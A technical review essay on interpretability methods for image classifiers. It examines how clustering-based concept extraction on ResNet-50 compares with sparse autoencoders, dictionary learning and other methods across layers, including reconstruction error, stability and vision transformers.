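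In 2024 the group described its diagrams as causal explanation graphs, but by 2026 it made no formal causal claim and listed stronger tests by intervention as future work. One such test, which needs no new tools, would be to subtract $u_j v_j$ from the original PFVs, keep the residual, and run the rest of the network. On the tiger cat photograph, this would show whether removing the boxer concepts is enough to correct the answer.

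## How the result depends on the layer

### From "red" to "dog body"

The concepts that Kim and colleagues chose to name cover larger and more specific things in later blocks of ResNet-50:

| Block | Concept | Class it helps to recognise |
|---|---|---|
| a lower layer | red | house finch |
| Layer2.3 | eye | foxhound |
| Layer3.2 | rounded cone | foxhound |
| Layer3.2 | round head | junco |
| Layer3.5 | bird chest | house finch, junco |
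| Layer3.5 | dog leg | foxhound |
| Layer4.2 | dog body | foxhound |

The group picked these seven examples, out of tens of thousands, from graphs of three classes. Better evidence comes from work that labels a network's channels layer by layer with a fixed procedure. For ResNet-50, *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) found relatively more colours and textures in the lower layers, and more animals and objects in the higher ones. It also links class-specific concepts in the later layers to more extensive training. Two copies of ResNet-50 with different weights may therefore have different concepts at the same block.

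*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) had people check the automatic labels for channels of AlexNet, an older classifier. Raters saw the image patches that activated a channel and voted on whether a phrase described most of them. Colours and textures dominated the first two convolutional layers, while parts, objects and scenes were more frequent in the fourth and fifth. The automatic labels described the patches less well in the lower layers, so the names of concepts in early layers probably need more checking.

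The number of kinds of part and the number of kinds of whole object that a network detects also peak at different depths. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) examined a VGG-16 trained on scenes. Channels in its last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object and 22 kinds of part. Two layers earlier, they matched only 28 kinds of object but 25 kinds of part. This fits the Seoul group's finding of a dog's leg in Layer3.5 and its body in Layer4.2.

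Both of these VGG-16 layers also had channels for eight colours, so simple features need not disappear as a network begins to represent objects. ResNet-50 can easily preserve them because each block adds its result to its input. In *From Colors to Classes*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) cite earlier work in which simple concepts passed through these skip connections and stayed available throughout the network. Layer4 may well have a concept for "red" that was never among the top five for any class in the group's graphs.

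All of this evidence concerns single channels. For clusters, the best evidence by layer comes from Wang and colleagues, who used clusters to detect seven parts of cars at VGG-16's third, fourth and fifth pooling layers. The third layer did worst, presumably because its positions cover too little of the picture to contain a whole part. The fourth and fifth had almost the same average precision overall, 0.45 and 0.47, but differed in which parts they detected better. From the fourth layer to the fifth, average precision fell from 0.92 to 0.83 for wheels and rose from 0.51 to 0.61 for windscreens.

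Wang and colleagues conclude that the deeper layer suits bigger parts. Headlights don't fit this explanation, since they are small and their score still rose from 0.41 to 0.55. The number of clusters may explain the rise. The fourth layer's scores come from 176 clusters, which the group made by merging similar ones. Without merging, that layer's 512 clusters scored 0.53 on headlights and 0.48 on average, so merging mattered about as much as the layer.

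### Three vectors to a cluster

The Seoul group always uses eight clusters per channel and a sample of 50,000 PFVs, so the average cluster halves in size from one stage to the next as the number of channels doubles.

| Stage | Clusters | PFVs per cluster | Centroid's similarity to the shared feature | Concepts each PFV illustrates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer1 | 2,048 | 24 | 0.98 | 0.4 |
| Layer2 | 4,096 | 12 | 0.96 | 0.8 |
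| Layer3 | 8,192 | 6 | 0.93 | 1.6 |
| Layer4 | 16,384 | 3 | 0.87 | 3.3 |

The fourth column is calculated for a hypothetical cluster in which each PFV is the sum of a feature shared by all members and an equally long part specific to its own photograph. The photograph-specific parts are at right angles to one another and to the shared feature. A single PFV then has a cosine similarity of 0.71 to the shared feature. Averaging $n$ PFVs keeps the shared feature at full length and shrinks the rest to $1/\sqrt{n}$ of its length, so the similarity rises to $1/\sqrt{1 + 1/n}$. The centroid of 24 members is almost purely the shared feature, while the centroid of three still contains a good deal of what is specific to each photograph.

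Three PFVs per Layer4 cluster is also only an average. If every cluster received one PFV and the other 33,616 fell among the clusters at random, about 2,100 clusters would hold only one PFV, and each of their centroids would be a copy of that vector. The actual number of single-PFV clusters depends on how the algorithm picks clusters to split, and the group does not report cluster sizes.

The last column assumes that each concept's ten exemplars come from the sample. The concepts in Layer4 then have 163,840 exemplars in total, drawn from 50,000 PFVs, so each PFV illustrates about three concepts on average. In Layer1, the exemplars would use fewer than half of the PFVs even if no two concepts shared one.

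Ten matching exemplars support a label, but they are much weaker evidence that the cluster is distinct from its neighbours. Two neighbouring centroids in Layer4 may share seven of their ten exemplars, and a person who labels them separately might call one "dog leg" and the other "brown fur" because of the three that differ.

Small clusters do have an advantage, because large ones can combine a small part with other features. When Wang and colleagues raised the number of clusters from 64 to 512, the score for wheels barely changed (0.93 to 0.94), but the score for headlights rose from 0.29 to 0.53 and for rear lights from 0.17 to 0.36. They also warn that using too many clusters for the available data risks overfitting, where the clusters reflect chance patterns in the sample.

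More data would allow fine clusters without this risk. Keeping 24 PFVs per cluster in Layer4 would take 400,000 PFVs. At one per image, these would require less than a third of ImageNet's training images and take up about 3.3 gigabytes. Keeping the cluster size equal would also separate the effect of depth from the effect of cluster size. At present, any difference between Layer1 and Layer4 could come from either, because Layer4's clusters are one eighth the size of Layer1's.

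### Reconstruction at eight blocks

In 2026, Kim and colleagues measured how well three sets of concepts rebuild PFVs at every other block. The first table gives the relative error, where 0 is perfect and an all-zero reconstruction scores 1.

| Block | Dictionary learning | Sparse autoencoder | Bisecting k-means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer1.1 | 0.5968 | 1.8952 | 0.3651 |
| Layer2.0 | 0.6103 | 1.5028 | 0.4633 |
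| Layer2.2 | 0.7795 | 1.2524 | 0.6159 |
| Layer3.0 | 0.6499 | 1.2617 | 0.5618 |
| Layer3.2 | 0.8235 | 1.5257 | 0.6855 |
| Layer3.4 | 0.7851 | 1.4643 | 0.6565 |
| Layer4.0 | not run | 0.5096 | 0.6051 |
| Layer4.2 | not run | 0.4816 | 0.5095 |

The second table gives the sparsity ratio, the share of concepts with a coefficient of zero. The brackets show the average number of concepts used per PFV, which follows from the ratio. At Layer1.1, for example, clustering uses 0.53% of 2,048 concepts, or about 11.

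| Block | Dictionary learning | Sparse autoencoder | Bisecting k-means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer1.1 | 0.9952 (10) | 0.9622 (77) | 0.9947 (11) |
| Layer2.0 | 0.9958 (17) | 0.9787 (87) | 0.9964 (15) |
| Layer2.2 | 0.9955 (18) | 0.9779 (91) | 0.9961 (16) |
| Layer3.0 | 0.9953 (39) | 0.9842 (129) | 0.9971 (24) |
| Layer3.2 | 0.9976 (20) | 0.9889 (91) | 0.9967 (27) |
| Layer3.4 | 0.9982 (15) | 0.9925 (61) | 0.9962 (31) |
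| Layer4.0 | not run | 0.9921 (129) | 0.9968 (52) |
| Layer4.2 | not run | 0.9913 (143) | 0.9936 (105) |

Clustering has the lowest error in the first six blocks, and the SAE has the lowest in both blocks of Layer4. The clustering error is smallest at Layer1.1, peaks at Layer3.2 and then falls. Squaring this error gives the residual's squared length as a percentage of the PFV's squared length, which is 13% at Layer1.1, 47% at Layer3.2 and 26% at Layer4.2.

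The reconstruction at Layer4.2 uses almost four times as many concepts as the one at Layer3.2, so we can't conclude that the concepts at Layer4.2 are better. Layer4 has twice as many channels, but the reconstruction there still uses roughly twice as many concepts per channel.

The lasso penalty $\lambda$ may also act differently from layer to layer. If all the PFVs and centroids in a layer were twice as long, the same coefficients would give four times the squared error but the same penalty. With $\lambda$ fixed, this would have the same effect as dividing $\lambda$ by four, so lasso would use more concepts and leave less error. The group does not report whether it adjusted $\lambda$ for each layer.

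The counts also cast doubt on the group's 2024 claim that a PFV captures a single coherent concept. The group's own decomposition uses about 11 concepts to reconstruct a PFV at Layer1.1 and 105 at Layer4.2, and both reconstructions are incomplete. Some of the 105 may be near-duplicates or have tiny coefficients, so a PFV may contain fewer distinct concepts than that, but probably not just one. An increase with depth is unsurprising, since a position in Layer4 draws on much of the photograph and may respond to a bird, a branch and the sky at once.

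### How fair is the comparison?

The SAE's error is above 1 in six of the eight blocks. At Layer1.1, the reconstruction error is almost twice the length of the PFV, so returning all zeros would have been far more accurate than using 77 concepts. SAE training is supposed to reduce this error, which suggests that the baseline was a poor fit in those blocks.

Part of the explanation could be how the group averaged the errors. Suppose a layer has one channel and two PFVs, 10 and 1, and an SAE returns 5.5 for both. Its total squared error is 40.5, compared with 101 for returning zero, so training would favor 5.5 over zero. But the relative errors are 0.45 and 4.5, which average about 2.5. A few short PFVs could raise the reported figure in this way. Still, an SAE with thousands of features should be able to return different values for 10 and 1, so the results for the first six blocks are weak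 evidence of what a well-trained SAE could do.

The SAE's coefficients also came from its own encoder, and a poor encoder can make good concept vectors look bad. Using lasso to compute the coefficients for the SAE's vectors would avoid this problem and keep the error from rising above 1.

In Layer4, where the SAE works properly, neither method is clearly ahead. At Layer4.0, the SAE has an error of 0.51 with 129 concepts, and clustering has an error of 0.61 with 52. A person who has to read the labels might prefer clustering's shorter list.

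Dictionary learning looks like a fairer baseline. At Layer2.0, Layer2.2 and Layer3.0, clustering has a lower error than dictionary learning and uses fewer concepts, which is the most impressive result in the comparison. This is rather surprising, because dictionary learning searches for vectors that give a low error with few coefficients, and it could find directions as good as the centroids.

This may be because the lasso penalizes long vectors less. Dictionary learning normally fixes its vectors at length 1, since it could otherwise reduce the penalty by making them longer. Suppose a PFV has length 10, $\lambda$ is 4, and each method uses a single vector pointing in the right direction. With a vector of length 1, lasso rebuilds a length of 6, for an error of 0.4. With a centroid of length 10, it rebuilds 9.6, for an error of 0.04. The group does not say whether it gave the vectors equal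 lengths. A fairer test would let each method choose, say, 20 concepts, then refit their coefficients without a penalty before comparing the errors.

The group also does not say whether the PFVs it rebuilt were among those it had clustered. Any overlap would make clustering look better than it is, and this effect would be largest in Layer4. If a cluster consists of three PFVs at right angles to one another, they have nothing in common, yet their centroid can rebuild each with an error of 0.82, because it contains a third of each. With 24 such PFVs, the error would be 0.98. If the group instead rebuilt PFVs from every position, only about 2% of those in Layer4 would have been in the clustered sample, though many others would come from positions next to the sampled ones in the same photographs.

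Overlap between training and evaluation data could also help the SAE in Layer4. With 16,384 features, its two matrices have 67 million weights, while the group's sample contains 102 million numbers. In Layer1, the matrices have only one million weights for 13 million numbers. If the SAE was trained on this sample, it had far more capacity to memorise PFVs in Layer4 than in Layer1, which might explain some of its success in Layer4. The group does not report how much data it used to train the SAE on ResNet-50. Testing all three methods on PFVs from unseen images would show whether overlap affects the results.

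*A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025) points out that many different sets of vectors can reconstruct the same activations equally well, so even a fair comparison of errors would not show which set is meaningful. Kim and colleagues use clustering to trace concepts through ResNet-50, a task for which they consider accurate reconstruction essential, and SAEs when they want features with a single meaning.

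### Insertion and deletion by block

In the group's 2024 insertion and deletion tests, clustering did best in most blocks. The SAE did worst in the early layers, but in Layer4 it had the largest insertion areas and also did better than clustering on the difference between the insertion and deletion areas.

At Layer1.0, the first block, clustering had the highest score once all the concepts had been inserted, which gave it the largest insertion area. Its deletion curve fell slowly, which would normally count against it, but Kim and colleagues explain that its reconstruction started from the highest score and so had further to fall. They use the difference between the insertion and deletion areas to balance the two effects.

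This pattern closely follows the reconstruction errors from 2026. If an SAE's reconstruction is further from the PFV than zero is, the rest of the network will probably misclassify the picture, however well the method ranks its concepts. The two results are therefore not independent reasons to prefer clustering in the early layers. The 2024 SAE also used settings from work on a language model, and the paper does not indicate that the group tuned them for ResNet-50.

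The Layer4 results count against the group's own method, since the SAE is at least competitive there on both tests. The main argument for clustering in that layer is therefore readability, which the group supports only with the grasshopper comparison. The clusters are also smallest in Layer4, and larger ones might do better.

### Vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts the picture into square patches and represents each patch as a vector called a token. Its layers use attention, which lets every token take in information from every other, whereas in ResNet-50 the region that influences a position grows gradually from layer to layer. Kim and colleagues treat each token as a PFV, and argued in 2024 that their approach should carry over to transformers because a convolution is a special case of attention. This is a reasonable argument for using tokens as the unit of analysis, but it doesn't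 show that clusters of tokens make good concepts.

In 2026 the group used SAEs to study the image half of CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions. Features that respond in scattered places were rare in early layers, where they mostly belonged to the class token, an extra vector that summarises the whole picture and has no position in it. They became more common in later layers. One feature, which the group named "Despair", responded most strongly at a background patch, although the evidence for it was spilled pills elsewhere in the picture. Another, which they named "Three", responded to three round objects, two dogs with a person, and the digit 3 on a ball.

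A token from the background may therefore represent something on the other side of the picture. This makes the pixel maps more important, because the patch at the token's own position could suggest the wrong label. If all the tokens in a photograph carry information about the whole scene, k-means may also group them by scene instead of by the object at each position. *VisualScratchpad* (2026) gives some reason to expect this. It trained SAEs at six of the 24 layers of another CLIP transformer and found colours and simple textures in the early layers, objects in the middle and whole scenes in the deepest ones.

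The Seoul group also drew concept graphs for a larger transformer, ViT-g-14. The group uses bisecting k-means by default for such graphs but does not say whether it did so here. It reports no reconstruction errors or insertion tests for clusters on any transformer, so nobody yet knows how well bisecting k-means works on them.

The nearest evidence comes from a different kind of clustering. In *Beyond Scalars*, Vielhaben, Bareeva and colleagues (2024) studied four twelve-layer transformers using about 320,000 ImageNet images. From each image they took one vector, the average of a 4×4 block of tokens, usually from near the centre. They compressed these vectors to at most 50 dimensions and looked for dense regions, leaving vectors in sparse regions unassigned. At layer 6, the clusters showed structures, shapes and parts of objects. By layer 11, the dog clusters in three of the four models lay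 close together, apart from the rest. The fourth model, trained on ImageNet's class labels, was less organised by meaning.

Later layers were also harder to cluster reliably. When Vielhaben and colleagues ran the procedure twice from different starting points, agreement between the runs fell with depth, to about 0.84 in most models (1 means identical results). Many vectors remained unassigned. They think this may be because they sampled too few vectors, though they had over six times as many as the Seoul group. Part of the instability may come from the compression step, which is not required for k-means.

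The study compared bisecting clustering with a flat k-means baseline by checking whether each layer's clusters agreed most closely with those of a neighbouring layer, as expected if clusters reflect what the model computes. For image tokens, k-means passed in 81% to 100% of layers, depending on the model, and bisecting clustering in 90% to 100%. For class tokens, k-means passed in 50% to 91% and bisecting clustering in 75% to 100%. This is mildly encouraging for clustering image tokens with k-means, but the check does not test whether people can interpret the clusters or whether the centroids can reconstruct the tokens.

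The rule of eight clusters per channel may also work poorly for transformers. Dorszewski and colleagues labelled 768 channels in each of the twelve layers of four transformers, choosing from 20,000 common English words. The early layers had fewer than 100 different labels and the late layers about twice as many. In the first layer of one model, 19 channels had the label "green". The rule would give 6,144 clusters at every layer, even though the number of different concepts grew with depth. This might split "green" into dozens of near-duplicates in the early layers and leave too few clusters for objects in the later ones.

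### Choosing a layer

The size of a feature is a good first guide to which layer to examine. Layer1 and Layer2 are suitable for checking whether ResNet-50 relies on red plumage, because a position there covers little more than a patch of colour. The later blocks of Layer3 are more promising for larger features, such as a bird's chest or a dog's leg. Layer4 is the natural choice for finding out why the network confused two classes, because its concepts are closest to the output.

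Reconstruction error also matters in experiments that remove concepts and observe how the output changes. Layer3.2 has some of the group's most appealing examples, such as "round head", but also the largest error, so it is a reasonable choice only if the experiment keeps the residual in place.

The choice of block within a stage may matter less than it seems. Every block in Layer3 has the same 1,024 channels and adds its result to its input, so a direction can keep its meaning from one block to the next. One can compare centroids from Layer3.2 and Layer3.5 directly by cosine similarity and look for the block where "bird chest" first appears. This does not work between Layer3 and Layer4, because their vectors have different lengths and channels.

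In Layer4, it would be wise to collect more PFVs before clustering or to ask for fewer clusters, and to discard any concept whose cluster has only one or two members. On a transformer, it would be wise to check first how far the pixel maps of some sample tokens spread beyond their own patches. If most of the maps cover the whole picture, an earlier layer will probably give clusters that are easier to name.

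## How other methods for finding concepts differ

Bisecting k-means is a sensible choice if PFVs form compact groups and the center of each group represents one concept. Other methods make different assumptions about how many concepts one activation contains and what shape a concept has. These assumptions matter more than algorithmic details, because a method can't find a kind of concept it can't represent, even with more data.

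### Four earlier methods

Wang and colleagues assume, like the Seoul group, that a concept is a pattern across all of a layer's channels. They cluster VGG-16's vectors at single positions, one class of images at a time, which gives each class its own list of centroids. They use k-means++, a version of flat k-means that spreads out its starting centres. By their own rough estimate, patches looked alike for about 70% of the clusters and about 30% of single channels. In their test on seven parts of cars, the clusters had an average precision of 0.45, about a third of the way from the best single channels (0.38) to a classifier trained on labelled points (0.58).

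O'Mahony and colleagues, in *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, start from a single neuron and assume that the images it responds to fall into a few distinct groups. For a channel in a late layer of Inception V3, they take the 100 images that activate it most, out of 130,000, and describe each image by the average activation of each of the layer's 2,048 channels. Bottom-up clustering merges the closest images until the remaining groups are further apart than a chosen threshold, which determines the number of groups. K-means then sorts the images into that many groups. After removing outliers and groups with fewer than five images, they take the mean of each group as a concept vector. Neuron 35 split into apples and sports scenes. Neuron 1 split into underwater scenes and scuba divers, but a higher threshold merged them again, so the user decides how fine the concepts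 are. Eight people answered four questions each, picking the image that did not belong, and made no mistakes. This is encouraging, but with only 32 answers, people who were right 91% of the time would still get them all right about one time in twenty.

*Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* (Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis, 2024) also splits from the top down, but it splits regions of an image instead of a pool of vectors. Given images of one class and a set of layers, it divides each image into regions with similar activations at the deepest layer, then divides those regions further at each earlier layer. Flat k-means then groups the masked regions into concepts, on the assumption that a region still makes sense without its surroundings. The output is a graph whose links show how much one concept contributes to another in a deeper layer. In the graph for "tow truck" in VGG-16, "wheels" and "asphalt"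 contribute to "wheel on the road". In the last layer, background concepts such as road and trees strongly influence the answer, as does the truck itself.

*CRAFT* (2023) instead treats each image region as a sum of concepts. Its starting point is a criticism of an earlier method, ACE, which puts every image segment into a single cluster. CRAFT takes random crops from images that the network assigns to one class and averages each crop's activations over the grid. It then approximates the table of activations $A$ by a product,

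$$A \approx U W^{\top},$$

where the columns of $W$ are concept vectors and each row of $U$ lists how much of each concept one crop contains. No entry of either matrix may be negative, so concepts can only add up and never cancel. If a concept is hard to read, the user takes the 10% of crops that contain most of it and factorises their activations again at an earlier layer. In an experiment where people used explanations to predict a classifier's answers, CRAFT helped significantly in two of three tasks. The method needs activations without negative values, so it would not work on the Seoul group's PFVs unless they came from after the ReLU.

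### Features that occur together

A cluster contains whole activation vectors, so clustering does not separate features that occur in the same vector. Suppose a layer has two channels, and that stripes add (4, 0) to a PFV while the colour red adds (0, 4). If each feature is either present or absent, there are four possible PFVs:

| Features present | PFV |
|---|---|
| neither | (0, 0) |
| stripes | (4, 0) |
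| red | (0, 4) |
| both | (4, 4) |

K-means needs four centroids to represent these cases, while a linear method needs only two directions, because the last PFV can be written as the sum of stripes and red.

With $n$ such features, the number of centroids can reach $2^n$. The Seoul group's 8,192 clusters per block in Layer3 equal $2^{13}$, so 13 independent features would use them all. Most features are absent from most positions, which reduces the number of combinations, but a layer that represents 100 features, with at most three at any position, still has 166,751 possible combinations.

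Lee Sharkey, an interpretability researcher who had clustered activations with colleagues in 2022, conceded the same limit in his own approach. He argued that a small region of activation space can have one meaning at one level of description even though that meaning is a combination of features. Clustering does not help separate those features. For example, a cluster of red stripes contains two features, but this is easy to miss because its exemplars look alike, a person can name it without trouble, and it would pass a decoy test.

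The objection is strongest for features that vary independently, such as an object's colour and its shape. If stripes and red always occurred together in the data, a linear method could not separate them either. If photographs contain only a small fraction of the possible combinations, thousands of clusters may be enough.

In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) tested how well different methods separate objects that appear together. They made twelve sets of 2,000 artificial images. Each image was a collage of four objects, such as gems, from a list of 9 to 20. They passed each image through a network, averaged its activations over the grid, and gave each method as many concepts as there were objects. An object's score is how accurately the strength of a single concept predicts whether the object is present. With ResNet-50, k-means scored 0.762 and a TopK SAE, which keeps only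 a fixed number of its strongest features, scored 0.815. Their archetypal SAE, which builds its concept vectors from averages of real activations, scored 0.963.

The k-means score is worse than it looks, because with 16 objects, for example, a method that always answered "absent" would be right 75% of the time. But the test also put the method at a disadvantage, because k-means assigns each image to one cluster and every image contained four objects. This should be less of a problem for the Seoul group's vectors, since a PFV from one position in a collage would mostly reflect one object. Representing activations as sums does not guarantee that a method will find the right parts, as the TopK SAE's modest score shows.

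### Can lasso separate them afterwards?

The Seoul group's lasso step, which writes each PFV as a sum of centroids, might recover the separate features.

In the example with stripes and red, centroids for the single features exist, but lasso will not use them for the PFV (4, 4). It can decompose this PFV into stripes plus red, with coefficients that sum to 2, or into the "both" centroid, with a coefficient of 1. The penalty is smaller for the second option, so the decomposition does not contain "red". Deleting the "red" concept would change nothing, and a researcher might conclude that the colour did not matter. To measure the total effect of red, the researcher would have to include every centroid that contains it.

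Researchers could detect this by running lasso on the centroids. If the sum of a few other centroids closely matches the "both" centroid, then the "both" centroid is a candidate for removal. Without it, lasso would decompose (4, 4) into stripes plus red.

The problem is harder if no centroid represents a single feature. Suppose a layer has ten features and every PFV contains exactly two of them. There are 45 pairs, so k-means with 45 clusters gives one centroid per pair. Lasso then reconstructs every PFV almost perfectly from a single concept. The reconstruction error and sparsity ratio both look excellent, even though none of the 45 concepts is one of the ten features.

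Feature $a$ can still be recovered from the centroids for pairs: half of the centroid for $a$ and $b$, plus half of the centroid for $a$ and $c$, minus half of the centroid for $b$ and $c$, gives $a$ alone. But nothing in lasso's objective favors this combination, because no PFV contains $a$ by itself. A linear method limited to ten vectors could rebuild all the PFVs only by finding directions that span the ten features. With 45 vectors it could also store the pairs, and a sparsity penalty would encourage this, since each pair would then need one coefficient instead of two. A large SAE can therefore also represent pairs instead of single features.

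An experiment with artificial data gives some support to recombining clusters. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) built activations by adding up points from known shapes, such as circles and spheres, and measured how well each method recovered the separate contributions. One method, a mixture of factor analysers (MFA), gives every cluster its own small set of directions. In its usual form, MFA assigns each activation to clusters with weights that add up to 1, and it explained 38% of the variance in the contributions. When the researchers kept the same directions but added up the clusters' contributions freely, the figure rose to 88%. An ordinary SAE explained 53%.

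The clusters' directions were therefore mostly useful, but the usual way of combining them lost much of the information. This result doesn't carry over directly to bisecting k-means, which keeps only one centroid per cluster, while each MFA cluster has several directions. The researchers also describe the free addition as a heuristic, not a coherent model of how the data arose.

### Stability between runs

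The main argument for clustering is that its centroids are averages of real activations, which Kim and colleagues call "explicitly data-derived". An SAE's vectors are not constrained to be averages of activations, so two training runs may produce different sets.

In 2025, Fel and colleagues measured this by training each method four times with different random seeds. They paired the concept vectors from two runs to maximize their average cosine similarity, and used that average as the stability score. A score of 1 means the runs found the same directions. The table gives results for DINOv2, a vision transformer, with 2,000 concepts per method.

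| Method | Stability | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE | 0.542 | 89.5% |
| JumpReLU SAE | 0.539 | 89.9% |
| Standard SAE | 0.710 | 83.9% |
| Semi-NMF | 0.925 | 67.4% |
| Convex NMF | 0.933 | 55.5% |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 0.927 | 89.3% |

Semi-NMF and convex NMF are variants of non-negative factorisation that accept negative activations. Both are stable but rebuild the activations much less accurately than the SAEs.

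Fel and colleagues take a score of about 0.5 to mean, as a first approximation, that half the concepts reappear in a new run and the other half are replaced by unrelated ones. The average could also be about 0.5 if every concept had a mediocre match. Either way, a researcher who named the concepts from one run could not rely on finding them in the next. In one example, the second most important concept for "rabbit" had no good match in another run, where the closest concept had a cosine similarity of 0.58.

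The archetypal SAE fixes this by using clustering. It starts from a table $C$ of 32,000 k-means centroids and builds its concept vectors as

$$D = WC + \Lambda .$$

The entries of each row of $W$ are non-negative and add up to 1, so each row of $WC$ is a weighted average of centroids. In the strict version, $\Lambda$ is zero, which keeps the concept vectors within the range of the data. The relaxed version allows a small $\Lambda$. In the table, it is far more stable than the TopK SAE and explains almost as much of the variance. The encoder still represents each activation as a sum of several concepts, so the method does not have to assign it to one cluster.

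A test on ResNet-50 also supports using averages of activations. For each class, Fel and colleagues looked for the concept vector closest to the direction that the final layer uses to score that class. With about 32,000 concepts, the average match was 0.31 for the TopK SAE and 0.61 for the strict archetypal SAE, whose concepts are averages of real activations. These averages were therefore much closer to directions that the network is known to use, at least next to the output.

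However, the stability comparison does not include k-means, and using averages of real activations does not make k-means stable. If the four PFVs from the example with stripes and red are equally common, k-means with two clusters can separate them by stripes, with centroids (0, 2) and (4, 2), or by colour, with centroids (2, 0) and (2, 4). The sum of squares is 16 in both cases, so which feature it finds depends on the random start.

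One run found stripes and the other found red, yet the best pairing of their centroids has an average cosine similarity of 0.89, so the stability score would hardly reflect the difference. Subtracting the overall average, (2, 2), from every centroid lowers the similarity to 0. A stability test for clustering should therefore centre the vectors first, or the direction that all centroids share will inflate the score.

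With four clusters, both runs would recover the same four centroids, whichever feature they split on first. In a real layer, early splits may affect the final result, and there appears to be no published stability test of bisecting k-means on network activations. Such a test should vary the images as well as the random start, because Fel and colleagues found that changing 5% or 10% of the data affected SAEs in much the same way as a new random seed did.

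### Clustering the differences

In the example above, splitting by stripes gives two centroids that each contain half the full amount of red. Subtracting one from the other cancels the red and leaves (4, 0), the direction for stripes alone. Cornet, Besançon and Le Borgne (2025) use a similar idea in *The Deleuzian Representation Hypothesis*. They pair up activations at random, subtract one from the other in each pair, and run k-means on the differences. The centroids of these clusters are the concept vectors.

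Subtracting one activation from another removes whatever the two have in common. In the example, a quarter of random pairs differ only in stripes and another quarter only in colour, so k-means gets many clean examples of each feature. This advantage shrinks as the number of features grows. With ten independent features, each present half the time, only about 1% of pairs differ in exactly one of them.

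Cornet and colleagues also weight the difference along each direction by the inverse of that direction's skewness, which measures how lopsided a distribution is. A direction on which most activations score near zero and a few score very high has a large skewness. Without the weights, such directions dominate the distances and produce many similar clusters. But rare features also have skewed distributions, so the weights reduce their influence too. A feature present in 1% of activations has a skewness of 9.8, compared with 2.7 for one present in 10%, so differences along the rarer feature get about 3.7 times less weight.

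They tested the method on five models for images, text and sound, with eight concepts per channel, the same ratio the Seoul group uses. The score measures how well the best single concept predicts a known attribute, such as the artist of a painting, and lower is better. The method scored best among the unsupervised methods on 13 of 20 tasks. For ImageNet classes in DINOv2, it scored 0.0055, compared with 0.0096 for a TopK SAE and 0.0044 for a method trained on the labels.

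The most relevant result for bisecting k-means comes from a comparison on paintings, using activations from CLIP:

| Clustered vectors | Skewness weights | Prediction loss | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | yes | 0.0133 | 24 |
| Differences | no | 0.0128 | 18 |
| Differences | yes | 0.0119 | 124 |

Effective rank estimates how many independent directions a set of concepts covers. K-means on the activations themselves produced 6,144 concepts that covered only about 24 independent directions, so many of them were nearly redundant. The table also shows that taking differences without the weights is not enough.

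Part of the benefit may come from removing the average activation, which subtraction does automatically. If the activations were not centred, the centroids all share a large common component, which makes the centroids look redundant. Clustering centred activations would show how much the differences add beyond centring. The experiment also used flat k-means on transformers, so the effective rank for PFVs in ResNet-50 could be quite different.

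Cornet and colleagues also provide the closest available evidence on the stability of k-means. They measured how strongly matching concepts from different runs correlated across the data, where 1 means perfect agreement. For ImageNet in DINOv2, their method scored 0.789, the TopK SAE 0.588 and a standard SAE 0.603. On paintings, the standard SAE scored 0.903 and their method 0.843. K-means can therefore be fairly stable on network data, but their method is a weighted version applied to differences.

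### Reading a concept and writing it

The Seoul group uses each centroid both to find exemplars and to rebuild PFVs. Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, argue that these tasks need different directions. An encoding direction is what a concept adds to the activation, while a decoding direction is a filter that measures how much of the concept is there.

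Suppose "wing" adds multiples of (1, 0) and "sky" adds multiples of (0.6, 0.8). A PFV with two units of wing and five of sky is (5, 4). Its inner product with (1, 0) is 5, which overstates the amount of wing because the sky direction also has a component along (1, 0). The filter (1, −0.75) gives the right answer, 2, because its inner product with the sky direction is zero.

Even a centroid that perfectly matched the encoding direction for "wing" could therefore select poor exemplars, because a PFV that contained only sky would have a cosine similarity of 0.6 to that centroid. Lasso largely avoids this problem when it rebuilds PFVs because it fits all the concepts together, but the search for exemplars compares PFVs with one centroid at a time.

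Doumanoglou and colleagues learn a filter and a threshold for each concept, and treat the concept as present when the filter's output exceeds the threshold. Training encourages each image patch to contain only a few concepts. They describe this as directional clustering because it groups activations by their position along a direction instead of their distance from a centre. They use a second set of vectors to estimate the encoding directions.

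Their training also uses the network's weights. It pushes the concept detectors toward uncertain outputs on the same activations for which the network's class prediction is uncertain, whereas k-means doesn't take into account what the network does with the activations. This training step improved measures of interpretability over the group's earlier way of using the weights in three of four cases, by up to 22.56% in relative terms. That is good evidence for the new step, but it doesn't show how the method compares with bisecting k-means.

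### Concepts as subspaces

Apart from MFA, the methods so far represent a concept by one vector or a pair of vectors, but some concepts vary in ways that one direction cannot express. InceptionV1, an early image classifier, has a well-known group of channels that each detect curves in a narrow range of angles. SAE features divide the angles in the same way, and k-means probably would too, with perhaps eight centroids at intervals of 45 degrees. A person would then have to name eight concepts that are all versions of "curve".

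The alternative is to represent a concept by a subspace, which contains all the combinations of a few directions. An early example is *Sparse Subspace Clustering for Concept Discovery (SSCCD)* (2022). Sparse subspace clustering writes each activation as a sum of a few other activations and groups those that help to rebuild one another. Activations in one group may be far apart, as long as they lie in the same subspace. For pictures of flamingos in ResNet-50, the groups included wing feathers, water, and legs with necks. The results still depended on the number of groups chosen. For police vans in VGG-16, "emergency lights" appeared only when the number was set above five.

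In 2026, Fel and colleagues adapted SAEs to the same idea. Their block-sparse featurizers divide the encoder's output into blocks of, for example, three numbers, and one version keeps only the blocks with the greatest length. A block's length shows how strongly a concept is present, and the position within the block shows which variety of the concept it is. In InceptionV1, a single block covered curves at every angle. On the artificial data where an SAE explained 53% of the variance in the separate contributions, the three versions of the method explained 93% to 97%. The researchers built these data to fit the assumption behind their method, so the result shows how well the method works when that assumption is true.

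Tests on DINOv3, a recent vision transformer, are better evidence that the assumption often holds. Even when blocks could use 16 dimensions, they used only about two to four on average. Blocks of two to four dimensions also gave the shortest description of the activations. Much of the saving comes from needing fewer bits to list which concepts are present. Identifying 10 active blocks out of 1,000 takes about 78 bits, while identifying 30 active directions out of 3,000 takes about 239 bits.

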